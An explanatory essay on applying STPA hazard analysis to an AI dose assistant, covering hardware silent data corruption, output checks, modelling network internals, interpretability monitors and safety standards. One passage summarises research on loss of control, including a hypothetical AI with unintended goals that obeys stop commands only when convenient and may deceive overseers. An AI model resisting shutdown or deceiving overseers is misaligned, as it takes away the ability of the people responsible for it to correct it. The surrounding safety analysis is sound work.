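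In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved copy of a model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, but not in the third or fourth. It jumped again in four of the remaining six, at different points from before. A software bug would normally recur at the same point, so the engineers took the machines offline to look for a defective GPU. Testing chips before deployment is not enough to prevent such faults. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in those tests, and 40% appeared about a year after deployment.

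### What silent corruption does to a learned component

Engineers can at least see that something is wrong when a training run crashes or the loss jumps. But Lei and colleagues report that most of the incidents in their study set off no alarm in the training software.

Ma and colleagues tested 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because of silent corruption, pairing each with a healthy machine running exactly the same training. They made the computation fully deterministic, so any difference between a pair came from the hardware. When they trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy counterpart, but the two models' weights drifted steadily apart. One machine computed correctly for about 450 steps before its model began to drift.

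A hardware fault can change a model's weights without making the model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned an existing language model on question-answering tasks, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. On a reading comprehension task, however, one faulty machine's model scored zero, while the healthy machine's reached 91% accuracy. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training, leaving no time to recover. Models on two other machines had similar jumps earlier and recovered.

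The experiments show that a normal loss curve is poor evidence that no corruption has occurred. They were small, with one machine per model, and each model spent its entire training on faulty hardware, so they do not show that silent corruption usually does harm.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the researchers flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications, at rates well above those of real hardware. In their first test, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. This is because flipping one of the seven fraction bits changes a bfloat16 number by at most half, while flipping the highest exponent bit turns 1 into infinity. In a second test, most flips left the final loss close to normal, but the weights changed no matter which calculation the researchers disturbed.

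They found that errors did much more damage in the backward pass, which calculates how to update the weights, than in the forward pass, which calculates the output. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), however, found that forward-pass errors had lasting effects in one place, the attention calculation, which determines how much each token influences the others. Protecting the vulnerable calculations slowed the training of two small models by 1.65% to 6.76%.

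A processor fault during training happens before the hospital receives the assistant, so a diagram of daily use does not cover it. From outside, weights changed by a faulty processor look the same as weights with a fault learned from the data. Even the vendor's analysts would miss the processor fault if they drew the training cluster as a single box with the loss as its only feedback.

### Why ordinary error detection misses it

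Most large computers use error-correcting codes in memory, which store a few extra bits with each number. The most common codes can correct one flipped bit and detect two. They protect numbers in storage but don't catch calculation errors. If a processor multiplies 7 by 8 and gets 54, the memory will store 54. Altenbernd and colleagues add that the codes fail when three or more bits flip. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found that the protected memory was not the source of the corruption.

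Engineers can check the calculation itself with a checksum. Suppose a chip multiplies two matrices, A and B, to get C. Adding up each row of C should give the same totals as adding up each row of B and multiplying A by the results. For example:

- A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with totals of 41 and 93.
- The row totals of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93.

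If the chip returned 51 instead of 50, the second row of C would add up to 94 and the error would be obvious. The check works perfectly with whole numbers, but in bfloat16 both calculations contain rounding errors, so the totals rarely match and engineers have to allow some tolerance. If the tolerance is too small, normal rounding sets off false alarms, and if it is too large, real corruption gets through. Ma and colleagues tried the method on their faulty machines and could not make it reliable.

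Stress tests can miss a faulty chip that fails only on particular numbers. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one bad GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a multiplication and repeated it about 920,000 times. The correct answer was about −8.6 × 10²⁰, but the chip occasionally returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The two ByteDance papers give different figures for how much standard tests miss. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues say that Nvidia's diagnostic suite found about 70%. The figures may cover different tests or different chips.

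Both teams repeat the real calculation and compare the results bit by bit. Lei and colleagues use checks that take little compute to pick out suspicious calculations, then repeat those when the GPUs would otherwise be idle, which slows training by 0.86%. Zheng and colleagues replay the training step that went wrong, using both suspect and healthy machines. These comparisons work only if healthy hardware always gives the same answer. A company that accepts small variations between runs, such as those from changing batch sizes, therefore loses its best way of spotting a faulty processor.

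### Networks inside the box

In a diagram of the system, networks run inside the "AI" box as well as along the arrows between boxes. Anthropic splits each of its models across tens of chips or more, so the chips have to exchange data just to find the most probable token. According to Thinking Machines, some Nvidia equipment adds numbers inside the network switches, so the network does part of the arithmetic. In training, the machines combine their results at every step, and according to Lei and colleagues, one corrupted value can spread rapidly across the whole cluster.

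Analysts whose diagrams show only processors would miss faults that arise between them. Error-correcting codes in memory do not catch errors on unprotected communication paths. Ma and colleagues had to assume that the links between their paired machines worked correctly. They had reasons for this assumption, since the machines had passed communication tests and the network had its own error checks, but a hazard analysis should still record it so that others can question it.

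A network can also contain connections that nobody intended. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in misconfigured tests had reached real organisations. A drawing based on the intended design would have no arrow for such a connection, so it would fail the transition condition. Feedback on the quality of the agents' work would not have revealed the connection either. Someone has to compare the drawing with the actual network and monitor its outgoing traffic.

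### Which faults need hardware in the drawing

Only some of these faults require analysts to go down as far as the chips:

| Fault | What a check on outputs can catch | What else the drawing needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | A large fall in average quality | The router and groups of servers |
| Out-of-place characters | Most cases | Nothing |
| Dropped token | Answers that break a stated rule | The token-selection step, and the kinds of chip it runs on |
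| Batch-dependent answers | Answers that break a stated rule | Server load, if anyone must be able to reproduce an answer |
| Silent corruption in training | Crashes, infinite values and some jumps in the loss | Individual processors, with feedback from repeated calculations |
| Unintended connection | Very little | The actual network |

An output check is enough when analysts can state the hazard as a rule that someone can apply to every output. The upper dose limit is such a rule, so the safety filter will stop an excessive dose whether the cause was a wrong server, a dropped token or a faulty chip. The check fails if the filter has the wrong patient weight or shares faulty hardware with the assistant. Analysts may therefore still need to diagram what the two share, even if they never analyse how a chip fails.

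Plausible wrong outputs are the hardest errors to catch at a high level of abstraction because they break no rule. When the assistant drafts 180 micrograms per minute instead of 160, all the feedback in the four-box drawing is consistent with a working system. Scoring many drafts might eventually reveal a pattern, but as the misrouted requests showed, that can take weeks or an impractical number of samples. Otherwise, the only way to find the error is to recompute the draft on equipment without the same fault, and someone has to know enough about the equipment to choose it.

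A hospital that rents its AI assistant can't repeat requests on different hardware itself, but it can require the vendor to do this for a sample of requests and report every mismatch. The hospital then adds a box for the vendor and an arrow for the reports to its diagram, and can leave the processors in the vendor's diagram.

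## Whether to model the inside of a learned component

The vendor's diagram can include routers, token selection and processors because engineers designed each of them to do a job. The learned component is harder to draw. Analysts could draw it as one box, or they could show the layers of its neural network, the successive stages of arithmetic that turn a patient's record into a drafted dose. But nobody decided what the middle layers should do. Training set their weights, and the vendor's engineers may be unable to say what any one layer contributes.

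Some safety researchers treat the learned component as a controller whose internals are unknown, judge it by its behaviour and put safeguards around it. Others include the network's layers in the diagram, and usually its training as well. The arguments for including the training are much better than those for including the layers.

### Treating the component like a person

Analysts already use STPA on systems with opaque controllers, because most control structures include people. They represent the clinician in the dose system as one box and don't need to model the clinician's brain.

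Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, extend this treatment to AI. They point out that humans and AIs both are "grown", depend on very large and somewhat inscrutable neural networks, and may behave deceptively. They add that STPA has handled cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive in charge of thousands of people.

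Barrett and colleagues' own analysis gives some idea of how much analysts can find without modeling the inside of an AI. They consider a human controller in charge of a process that contains an AI and ask, at each point in the control loop, what an advanced AI could disturb. In one scenario, the AI's goals differ from those its designers intended, and it obeys a command to stop only when stopping does not interfere with its goals. They class this as a fault in the human's process model, because the human wrongly assumes that the AI has the intended goals. Analysts can write that scenario without knowing how a network represents a goal, but detecting such a goal before the AI acts on it might well require looking inside the network.

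Barrett and colleagues also list ways in which AIs may differ from people: speed, optimisation pressure and the scale on which they could deceive. A diagram of a component's layers would not help analysts with any of these. Speed belongs next to the arrows, as a time that analysts compare with the overseers' reaction time. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes a component towards whatever scores well, including loopholes, so it belongs in a drawing of training. Scale matters because one AI can hold thousands of conversations at once, which a drawing of a single conversation would not show.

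Another weakness of the comparison is that analysts know a great deal about people. They can expect a clinician who handles difficult prescriptions to notice a weight without a unit, and they can ask the clinician afterwards what happened. A learned component may do well on the difficult cases and still fail on the missing unit. If asked for its reasons, it will produce an explanation, but this may not match the calculation that produced the dose. Analysts can therefore model the component as a closed box, as they would a person, but they shouldn't assume that its mistakes will look like a person's.

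Analysts who don't model the inside of a learned component have to do more analysis of what surrounds it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats the safeguards around the component as controllers. These safeguards include input and output checks, redundant sensors, staff training and government regulation. Each can take unsafe control actions, such as suppressing a correct answer, so analysts repeat STPA after adding a safeguard.

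### Copies share their errors

A stronger objection to the comparison with people is that two copies of the same network, given the same record, will tend to make the same mistakes. Hospitals often ask a second clinician to check a risky dose, and the check is valuable because two people seldom make the same mistake about the same patient. A vendor could offer a second copy of the assistant as the checker, but that check would be less valuable.

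Suppose each checker misreads a weight without a unit with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two always err together. The probability that both misread it is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With an invented error rate of 1 in 100, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both misread the weight |
|---|---|
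| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checkers' errors makes a joint error about eleven times as likely as it would be if the checkers were independent. With a correlation of 1, the second copy adds nothing. Errors can also be correlated across hospitals. A vendor's update can introduce the same misunderstanding of a unit everywhere on the same day, whereas a clinician with that misunderstanding endangers only their own patients.

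People share errors too. Two clinicians who trained from the same textbook, or who look at the same misleading screen, are not independent. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, and an ordinary control structure hides it by showing "assistant" and "checker" as two separate controllers. Barrett and colleagues exclude interactions between several AIs from their scope, so their prompts would not help much here.

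Analysts can account for two boxes running the same network without modeling its layers. They can mark the shared network on the drawing, as they would a shared power supply, and treat an error in it as a common-cause fault. They can also estimate ρ by giving both copies the same difficult records and counting how often they fail together.

### One method for a formula and an image generator

More evidence for the closed box comes from Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*. They applied STPA to three systems that contain very different learned components:

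- a linear regression that warns doctors in the Netherlands of late-onset sepsis in premature babies
- a reinforcement learning agent that adjusts a diabetic patient's insulin
- a text-to-image generator that artists use for storyboards

They turned the experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) and concluded that STPA's concepts and steps carried over with a few adaptations, which slightly understates the changes they describe. They report that the search for unsafe control actions needed minimal modification, but that the first step, in which analysts choose losses and boundaries, needed "a substantive reinterpretation". The losses in the storyboard case, for example, include loss of creativity and loss of diversity.

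The boundaries matter most for the choice of level. Rismani and colleagues drew three for each system, around processes such as collecting data, developing the component and using it, and made a control diagram for each boundary, nine in all. Developers control the data and the design but not what the component learns, and the people involved reported that they could see little of its internal representations. For the image generator, a boundary around the component would therefore have enclosed something that nobody could steer directly.

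PHASE also lets a component change roles. The sepsis warning is advice as long as doctors may ignore it. If the hospital requires them to use it, the system constrains their decisions and becomes a controller. The dose assistant would also become a controller if the hospital required clinicians to accept its drafts. The arrow that counted as feedback would then be a control action, even though nothing inside the network had changed.

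The other adaptation, by Rismani and colleagues, adds loss scenarios for changes over time, in which retraining, an update or a wider range of uses outpaces the existing safeguards.

Anyone can read the inside of a linear regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, but nobody can read an image generator that way. Yet the analyses of these systems produced the same broad kinds of finding, including poor design decisions, failures of coordination and missing feedback between teams. This suggests that an analysis at this level depends little on whether people can read the component's inside. Rismani and colleagues did not compare their results with an analysis that modelled the inside, so the study does not show that leaving it out misses nothing. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and four people tested the guideline.

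### Three levels in an underwater vehicle

Attempts to model the inside of a learned component began with another method, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. A team divides a plant into nodes, such as a pipe or a tank, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "early" to each node's attributes. For example, applying "no" to "flow" gives the deviation "no flow", and the team asks what could cause it and what harm would follow.

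Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, adapted this to systems with learned components. Their method, HILLS, has three levels, which they tried out on an underwater vehicle that finds a dock with a camera and an object detector:

| Level | Examples of nodes | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | The camera sends nothing, the vehicle takes no action, and it drifts off course |
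| Development of the component | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, deployment | People label images wrongly, and the detector becomes less accurate |
| Inside the component | Feature extraction, object detection | The network extracts the wrong features and gives a wrong output |

Findings at the two lower levels are called "latent hazards" because a wrong label cannot hurt anyone until it affects the vehicle. Analysts treat each layer as a node in a network of up to five layers, and group layers into blocks in a bigger one, as Qi and colleagues did for their detector. They assume that hazards are easier to fix at higher levels, so a team may choose not to model the inside of the network if it has already found and mitigated every hazard elsewhere.

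The entries for the inside of the network are the best test of whether that level adds anything. The causes in the six entries the paper prints are too few layers, a wrong setting, an unsuitable kernel size (the size of the image patch that a layer looks at), an excessive learning rate (the size of each training update), and, in two entries, an unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image. All of these are developers' choices. The remedy in five entries is to choose better, and the other entry recommends explainability tools to find the fault. Analyzing the inside of the network therefore produced instructions for the development team, which already had its own level in the analysis.

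Linking the levels is also difficult. Qi and colleagues suggest matching guide words across levels. If "no action" appears at the system level and "no localisation" lower down, analysts should consider whether the two are causally related, and the higher-level deviation may be the main reason for the lower-level one. They acknowledge that this works only if experts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a network of probabilities that connects causes, threats and remedies across levels, but its numbers are illustrative, and they call its practical use an open challenge.

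### From HAZOP to STPA

A 2023 method called DeepSTPA applied the same idea to STPA. Its developers surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learned components and found that none had modelled the inside of a component. They added control loops for data and training, and modelled the network layer by layer so that analysts could trace root causes to particular layers. They compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on a car's automatic emergency braking.

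A more detailed diagram will almost always produce more entries than a coarse one. If analysts replace one box with a chain of 50 layers, the chain has 49 internal arrows, and four types of unsafe control action per arrow give them 196 new cells to consider. But all 49 arrows lead to the same output, and a car that fails to brake is one hazard however many layers contributed. A better measure would be how many entries lead engineers to a remedy that the coarse analysis would have missed.

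In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach to a system that drives a car on the motorway. They follow it through five stages (information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment) and divide the learned component into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning. They argue that ordinary STPA, with the whole driving system in one box, cannot show how the modules affect each other and would have missed most of the unsafe control actions in their table.

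The table is weak evidence for that claim. Kou and colleagues print only a selection of entries, chosen to illustrate the method's broader coverage. They highlight eight as hard to find with ordinary STPA. Two concern the design of driving scenes, three concern data preparation, and three concern the training of the internal modules, so five of the eight don't require an analyst to model the inside of the component. They also compare their method with STPA restricted to daily operation, although Leveson's own diagrams cover development too.

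There is a better case for modeling the modules that Kou and colleagues describe than for modeling layers, because the modules are designed. Kou and colleagues distinguish two kinds of end-to-end driving system. A monolithic system turns sensor data into commands in a single network. A modular system, the kind they study, keeps separate parts with explicit interfaces but trains them together. A perception module has a defined function, and engineers can compare its output with the actual road. An analyst can write "the perception module does not report a vehicle that is merging", and a test driver can check whether this happens.

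Joint training somewhat weakens the division between modules. If perception tends to place vehicles slightly too far away, the planner may learn to compensate by braking early. If an engineer later corrected perception alone, the planner would then brake too soon. Analysts who draw the designed modules should include this interaction. It is a reason to draw the modules, but also a reason not to trust their labels completely.

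### Does a layer have a job?

The dose assistant's language model is closer to the monolithic kind. A layer in the middle of the network receives a list of numbers and outputs another list. Nobody gave the layer a goal, which it would need to count as a controller.

The four types of unsafe control action are hard to apply to a layer inside a learned component. A layer passes on its numbers every time, in a fixed order, so "missing", "mistimed" and "wrong duration" do not apply unless the serving stack has a fault. The remaining type is a layer passing on harmful numbers. To recognise these, analysts would need to know the right numbers, and no specification of them exists.

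They cannot recover one from the network's behaviour either, because different layers can add up to the same component. Take a toy network with two layers that drafts the normal dose, 2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, for a patient of 80 kilograms:

- In network A, the first layer passes on 80 and the second multiplies it by 2, which gives 160.
- In network B, the first layer passes on 8 and the second multiplies it by 20, which also gives 160.

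The two networks give the same dose for every patient. An analyst who studied A might require the first layer to pass on the weight in kilograms, but B violates this requirement and is just as safe. Real networks allow many more such rearrangements, and retraining a component need not produce the same one. A requirement on a layer may therefore no longer fit after the vendor's next update, whereas a coarse requirement applies to every implementation.

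Layers near a network's input or output are sometimes an exception, because they have a specified function. An object detector's final layers must produce boxes and labels, and a language model's last layer must produce a score for each token, because other software depends on the result. The blocks that HILLS uses, feature extraction and object detection, are also defined by function, although the term "feature extraction" gives little detail about which features the network should extract.

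### Finding functions after training

Parts of a trained network can also have functions that nobody assigned. Interpretability researchers look for these functions, and their findings could in principle let analysts diagram parts that the designers did not specify. Analysts should then ask how strong the evidence is that each part does what its label implies.

Tools that measure contributions do not settle whether to model the inside of a learned component. Qi and colleagues propose using explainability methods to find which layer contributed most to a wrong output, and cite a 2015 technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the output's score among the units of the last hidden layer according to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back to the input. A score of 10 might split into 7 and 3 in one layer and into 4, 4 and 2 in the layer before. In the standard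 form of the technique, every layer's shares add up to the same total, so the method can rank units or pixels but cannot show which layer contributed most. Even a large share shows only that a unit mattered for this output and leaves the unit's function unknown.

Intervention gives better evidence. Suppose researchers suspect that a certain pattern of activity in the assistant's network represents the unit of the patient's weight. They could check this in three steps:

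1. They feed in many records, some in pounds and some in kilograms, and see whether the pattern predicts the unit the assistant goes on to use.
2. They take a record in kilograms, change the pattern to the one for pounds and leave everything else alone. If the pattern does what they think, the drafted dose should fall by a factor of 2.2.
3. They repeat both tests on unusual records, including some without a unit, and again after every update.

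A pattern that passes all three belongs in the drawing. Its box would be labelled "interpretation of the unit" and would not correspond to a layer, because the pattern may be spread over many layers.

Such a box is most useful if somebody acts on it. The vendor could read the pattern while the assistant works and send it to the safety filter, which would hold back a draft if the assistant had assumed a unit that was not in the record. This would add a feedback arrow to the drawing. Checking outputs could not replace that feedback, because the drafted dose alone does not show that the assistant assumed the unit.

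The reading would have to be very accurate, however. Suppose that the assistant misreads the unit in 1 of every 1,000 drafts, and that the monitor catches 95% of these errors and wrongly flags 1% of the sound drafts. In 100,000 drafts, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 errors and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Clinicians may stop paying attention to alarms that are usually false.

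Hazard analysis methods do not yet rely on this kind of evidence. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) use interpretability techniques to look for critical decision points, but they concede that they cannot fully interpret the network's decisions, and they rely on statistical correlations between conditions and unsafe behaviour. For now, it seems sensible to add internal functions to the analysis one at a time, each with its own tests, and to treat the rest of the network as a black box.

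### Dividing the task instead of the network

Like DeepSTPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues start from the problem that drawing a whole network as one box gives analysts very little to analyse. They divide the network's mission into phases rather than modelling its internals. In their example, a small drone must carry a package through a forest, staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and delivering within half a metre of its target. A single network learns the entire flight over 20 million training steps. The analysts then test it separately on three subtasks: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

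For each subtask, they ask how the drone's actions could be excessive, late, missing or wrong for the context. To find out why, they add noise to the sensors, block up to half the field of view, delay the images and the motors, and vary the wind and fog. These experiments replace much of the control-structure reasoning that STPA analysts normally do. They use the results to limit where the drone may fly and to change its training. If it lands badly in wind, for instance, the developers can train it in more varied wind and penalise hard touchdowns.

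Unlike a layer, a subtask has a meaning, because people know what a good landing is. The division into subtasks also still applies after retraining, but it can leave gaps. Senczyszyn and colleagues identified their three phases from successful flights, and none of them is recovery from a violent manoeuvre, although failure to recover is one of their three hazards. The test for obstacle avoidance starts the drone at a fixed distance from the obstacle, whereas in a real flight the drone arrives with whatever speed and tilt it had at the end of the previous phase. The handover between phases could therefore go wrong even if each phase passes its test.

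The number of tests is another limit. The experiments vary eight conditions, and testing every combination of five settings per condition would take 390,625 tests for each subtask. Senczyszyn and colleagues focus on the combinations that seem most important and state that the method offers no formal guarantee.

Analysts could divide the dose assistant's work in the same way, into finding the weight, converting the unit, calculating the dose and writing the draft. The assistant may not carry out these steps separately, or at all. The analysts can still test each step from outside, for example with records that differ only in the unit.

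### Training has controllers

Most of what these methods found by looking inside the component came from how people build it. The HILLS entries for the inside of the network traced back to developers' settings, five of the eight entries that Kou and colleagues highlight are about scenes and data, and the remedies for the drone include changes to its training. PHASE found problems of this kind without modeling the inside of a network. In one of its recurring scenarios, a team trains a component on data that another team collected earlier, and the two teams exchange no feedback.

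Training also fits STPA without any stretching. People with authority make decisions, give instructions and receive reports, so a drawing of training has real controllers in it. For the dose assistant, part of the analysis might look like this:

| Controller at the vendor | Control action | When the action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Releases a set of training records | Few of the records give weights in pounds |
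| Developers | Set what training rewards | Training rewards a complete draft even if the assistant guessed a missing unit |
| Evaluators | Approve the assistant for release | No test record lacked a unit |

Every entry has an owner who can change something, and no entry refers to a layer. The drawing also prompts analysts to ask how the data team would learn about a wrong dose in a hospital. That feedback requires an arrow from the clinician back to the vendor. Faults in the training hardware can go in the same drawing.

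A team with limited time should therefore model the training process before it models any layers. Modeling the layers would be more useful if a vendor could show that a particular internal function causes a particular error, that the function is still there after an update, and that someone can monitor or change it. Without that evidence, the vendor's engineers can respond to an entry such as "layer 31 passes on the wrong value" only by retraining the component and testing it again, which they could have decided to do without modeling the inside of the component.

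## Deciding where to stop

Analysts have to decide, for each box in the drawing, whether to analyze its internal details. They can waste effort on details such as layer 31 of the model, but if they stop too early, they can miss that the record program caches patients' weights by bed number.

Researchers and standards bodies offer several rules for deciding where to stop but have not agreed on one. *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2023) cites an earlier study by Mallya and colleagues, who found a lack of principles for STPA, including for choosing a suitable level of abstraction.

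### Stopping when there is a solution

The simplest rule is to stop adding detail to a scenario once someone has found a way to prevent it. In *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) tells analysts to start with a small number of broad scenarios and look for solutions, such as a new requirement, another kind of feedback or a different division of responsibilities. He tells them to add design detail to a scenario only if they have not found a solution. Counterexample-guided refinement, by contrast, adds detail when the coarse model gives a wrong answer.

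Thomas sorts the broad scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop the problem lies. One unsafe control action for the dose system was that the clinician approves a dose above the limit for the patient's weight. It gives these scenarios:

| Where the problem lies | Scenario | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The screen correctly shows that the dose is above the limit, and the clinician approves it anyway. | Require a second clinician to confirm such a dose. |
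| Feedback | The dose is above the limit, but the screen does not show this. | Show the weight and the limit next to the dose. |
| Path of the command | The clinician does not approve the dose, but the pump receives an approval. | Make the pump reject approvals that lack the clinician's electronic signature. |
| Controlled process | The pump receives no approval for the dose but delivers it anyway. | Measure the flow separately and stop the pump if it is too fast. |

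All four solutions fit the four-box drawing. The assistant could draft an excessive dose for dozens of reasons, and the analysts don't need to know any of them to recommend a separate flow meter.

Thomas argues that the fixed classes also make the scenarios easier to review for gaps. He lists 14 projects and theses since 2016 and reports that the approach found previously overlooked scenarios and causes in all of them. He developed the approach, so this record comes from an advocate. He concedes that the approach takes longer to learn and that nobody is sure whether it takes longer to carry out.

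His rule leaves open what counts as a solution. Showing the weight next to the dose helps if the assistant misread the weight, but not if the record program supplied another patient's weight, because the screen would show that weight too. A solution justifies leaving a box closed only if it works whatever goes wrong inside the box, so it can't depend on anything inside it.

As Eclipse warns, a solution also needs its own analysis. The flow meter, for example, could stop the pump when a patient with a clot needs the drug. In *SHARCS*, Salehi Fathabadi, Hoang and Butler repeat the analysis for each component that a remedy introduces, as they did for the secure room. The analysis goes down a level only when a remedy adds a component, not for every part of the system.

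### Handing the lower levels to another method

Analysts can also end the STPA and study the lower levels with another kind of analysis, which Eclipse allows. Besides code review and fault injection, Eclipse suggests writing down how the team expects people to use the software, running it under heavy load or for long periods, or adding monitoring to find out how it behaves. The team could also carry out a new STPA with its own losses and control structure.

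SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes guidance on STPA as J3187. The current edition, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), applies to any industry. The 2022 edition was for cars. According to Nouri and colleagues, it distinguishes vehicles, systems and subsystems, and for subsystems it recommends fault trees or a failure modes analysis of the design.

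That advice suits the pump's motor, a network link or a processor, which have known ways of failing. It suits a learned component badly, so for that component analysts would do better to switch to tests on difficult records and an analysis of its training.

Nouri and colleagues object to the recommendation for another reason. If a carmaker uses STPA and its suppliers use something else, engineers can't easily trace a hazard on the road down to a supplier's results. Nouri and colleagues propose a version of STPA called Sub-STPA. The supplier starts from the requirements it receives from the level above, instead of from losses and hazards. It draws only its own parts and treats everything outside them as the controlled process.

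Their example is a camera system that detects objects for a self-driving car. A diagram that includes the systems around it has eight boxes, while a diagram of the camera system alone has two. They conclude that the full analysis needs about four times the effort and cost, but this figure is only the ratio of the boxes, and they did not time anyone doing the work.

They also interviewed 14 safety experts from the Swedish car industry. Twelve said that carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details. Eleven would recommend Sub-STPA to a supplier, and the interviewers had not revealed which of the two methods was their own. The experts judged from an explanation and an example, so their preference shows that the method looks practical but is weak evidence of how many hazards it finds.

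The finding about secrecy matters more for AI. A hospital that rents its assistant may have to analyse the vendor's system as a single component because it can't see inside, which is no evidence that the system is safe. Sub-STPA lets the analysis continue by dividing it between the hospital and the vendor. But if each supplier draws only its own parts, none of them will notice that two suppliers rely on the same data centre, so the hospital has to ask each supplier which data centre it uses.

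### What the standards add

SAE's J3187 is guidance. In March 2025, SAE also published a formal standard, J3307, titled *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025). According to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025), J3307 covers what an analysis must include, and J3187 covers how to do it. Vernacchia chairs the group that wrote both. J3307 has an appendix on applying the steps of STPA according to the level of abstraction. It also includes advice to keep up with improvements to the method, and Vernacchia gives Thomas's new approach to scenarios as an example.

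The standard's stated purpose affects where an analysis can stop, because it includes flaws across several layers of control, from the physical and data layers up to management and regulators, as well as common-cause failures and other conditions "that defeat planned mitigations". A hospital team could therefore hardly claim to have followed J3307 if it relied on a safeguard without asking what might disable it. More specific help for hospitals may follow. In September 2025, Vernacchia's *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* listed an appendix on medical devices among those his group was developing for J3187.

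ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, approaches levels through requirements. Nouri and colleagues describe four levels of them. Applied loosely to the dose system, they might look like this:

| Level of requirement | Example for the dose system |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The patient does not receive an overdose. |
| Functional safety requirement | Something other than the assistant blocks excessive doses. |
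| Technical safety requirement | The pump compares every approved rate with a limit based on the patient's weight. |
| Hardware and software requirements | The pump's program rejects a rate above the limit before the motor starts. |

Nouri and colleagues say that such a hierarchy of requirements needs at least three levels of safety analysis to connect each requirement to the one above, and that a self-driving car may need more than five. Analysts therefore have a reason to continue to a more detailed level even after they have found a solution, because someone has to build it. They can stop when each requirement is specific enough for whoever is responsible for it to implement and test.

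Nouri and colleagues also claim that the approach in the *STPA Handbook* ends in a single detailed drawing with no closed boxes. That seems too strong, because reverse thrust stayed a closed box in the handbook's own wheel brake example. Their claim that the handbook gives little guidance on dividing an analysis between companies is better supported.

A learned component often causes trouble without malfunctioning, as when the assistant reads 176 pounds as 176 kilograms. For cars, a different standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Nouri and colleagues report that the standard recommends STPA but also lacks guidance on using the method at several levels across several companies.

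### The cost of detail

Suppose a drawing has three controllers with 10 control actions between them. Each action needs four questions, one for each type of unsafe control action, so the analysts have 40 questions to answer. If they split each controller into five parts with four actions each, they have 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 actions and 240 questions.

If three yes-or-no conditions matter for each action, such as whether the patient has a clot, there are eight contexts, and both figures are multiplied by eight. The coarse drawing then has 320 combinations and the detailed one has 1,920. At five minutes per combination, the analysis takes about 27 hours for the coarse drawing and 160 hours for the detailed one.

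The search for causes adds more work. In the coding-agent study, a table of 28 cells led to about 250 loss scenarios. At the same rate, 240 cells would lead to more than 2,000. Someone would have to read them all, even though many would be repetitive or quick to dismiss.

Splitting one controller takes much less work. If the assistant had four of the 10 actions and the analysts split only the assistant, they would have 26 actions and 104 questions. Analysts can therefore usually keep most of the drawing coarse and add detail to the few boxes that need it.

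Detail also creates work after the analysis is finished. Nouri and colleagues point out that if one drawing shows every company's parts, every company has to check each change for effects on its own part. For example, if a team renames a signal inside the pump, the assistant's vendor could have to recheck its tables.

Graydon, Neogi and McCormick (2024), in *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process*, describe hazard analysis as people working through a system and asking what-if questions. The steps have to be small enough that the analysts don't overlook something important, and big enough that they can finish. Graydon and colleagues work on new kinds of aircraft, where they recommend looking most closely at whatever is new. By that standard, the hospital's analysts can treat a familiar pump as a single component and spend the hours they save on the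 assistant. They would still need to look at how the pump and the assistant interact, because the combination is new.

### The dose assistant at four levels

Suppose the hospital adds a dose-range check to the pump. A small program takes the patient's weight from the bed's built-in scale, multiplies it by 2.5 micrograms per minute, and rejects any rate above the result. The analysts could examine the system at four levels: the clinic, the clinician's application, the serving stack and the processors. At each level, they would ask whether a constraint enforced at a higher level already covers the levels below.

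For overdoses, the analysts may be able to end their analysis at the level of the clinic. If the patient weighs 80 kilograms, the check blocks any rate above 200 micrograms per minute, whatever went wrong in the assistant. The analysts still have to confirm that the scale is accurate and that nobody can switch the check off without good reason, but both questions concern the clinic.

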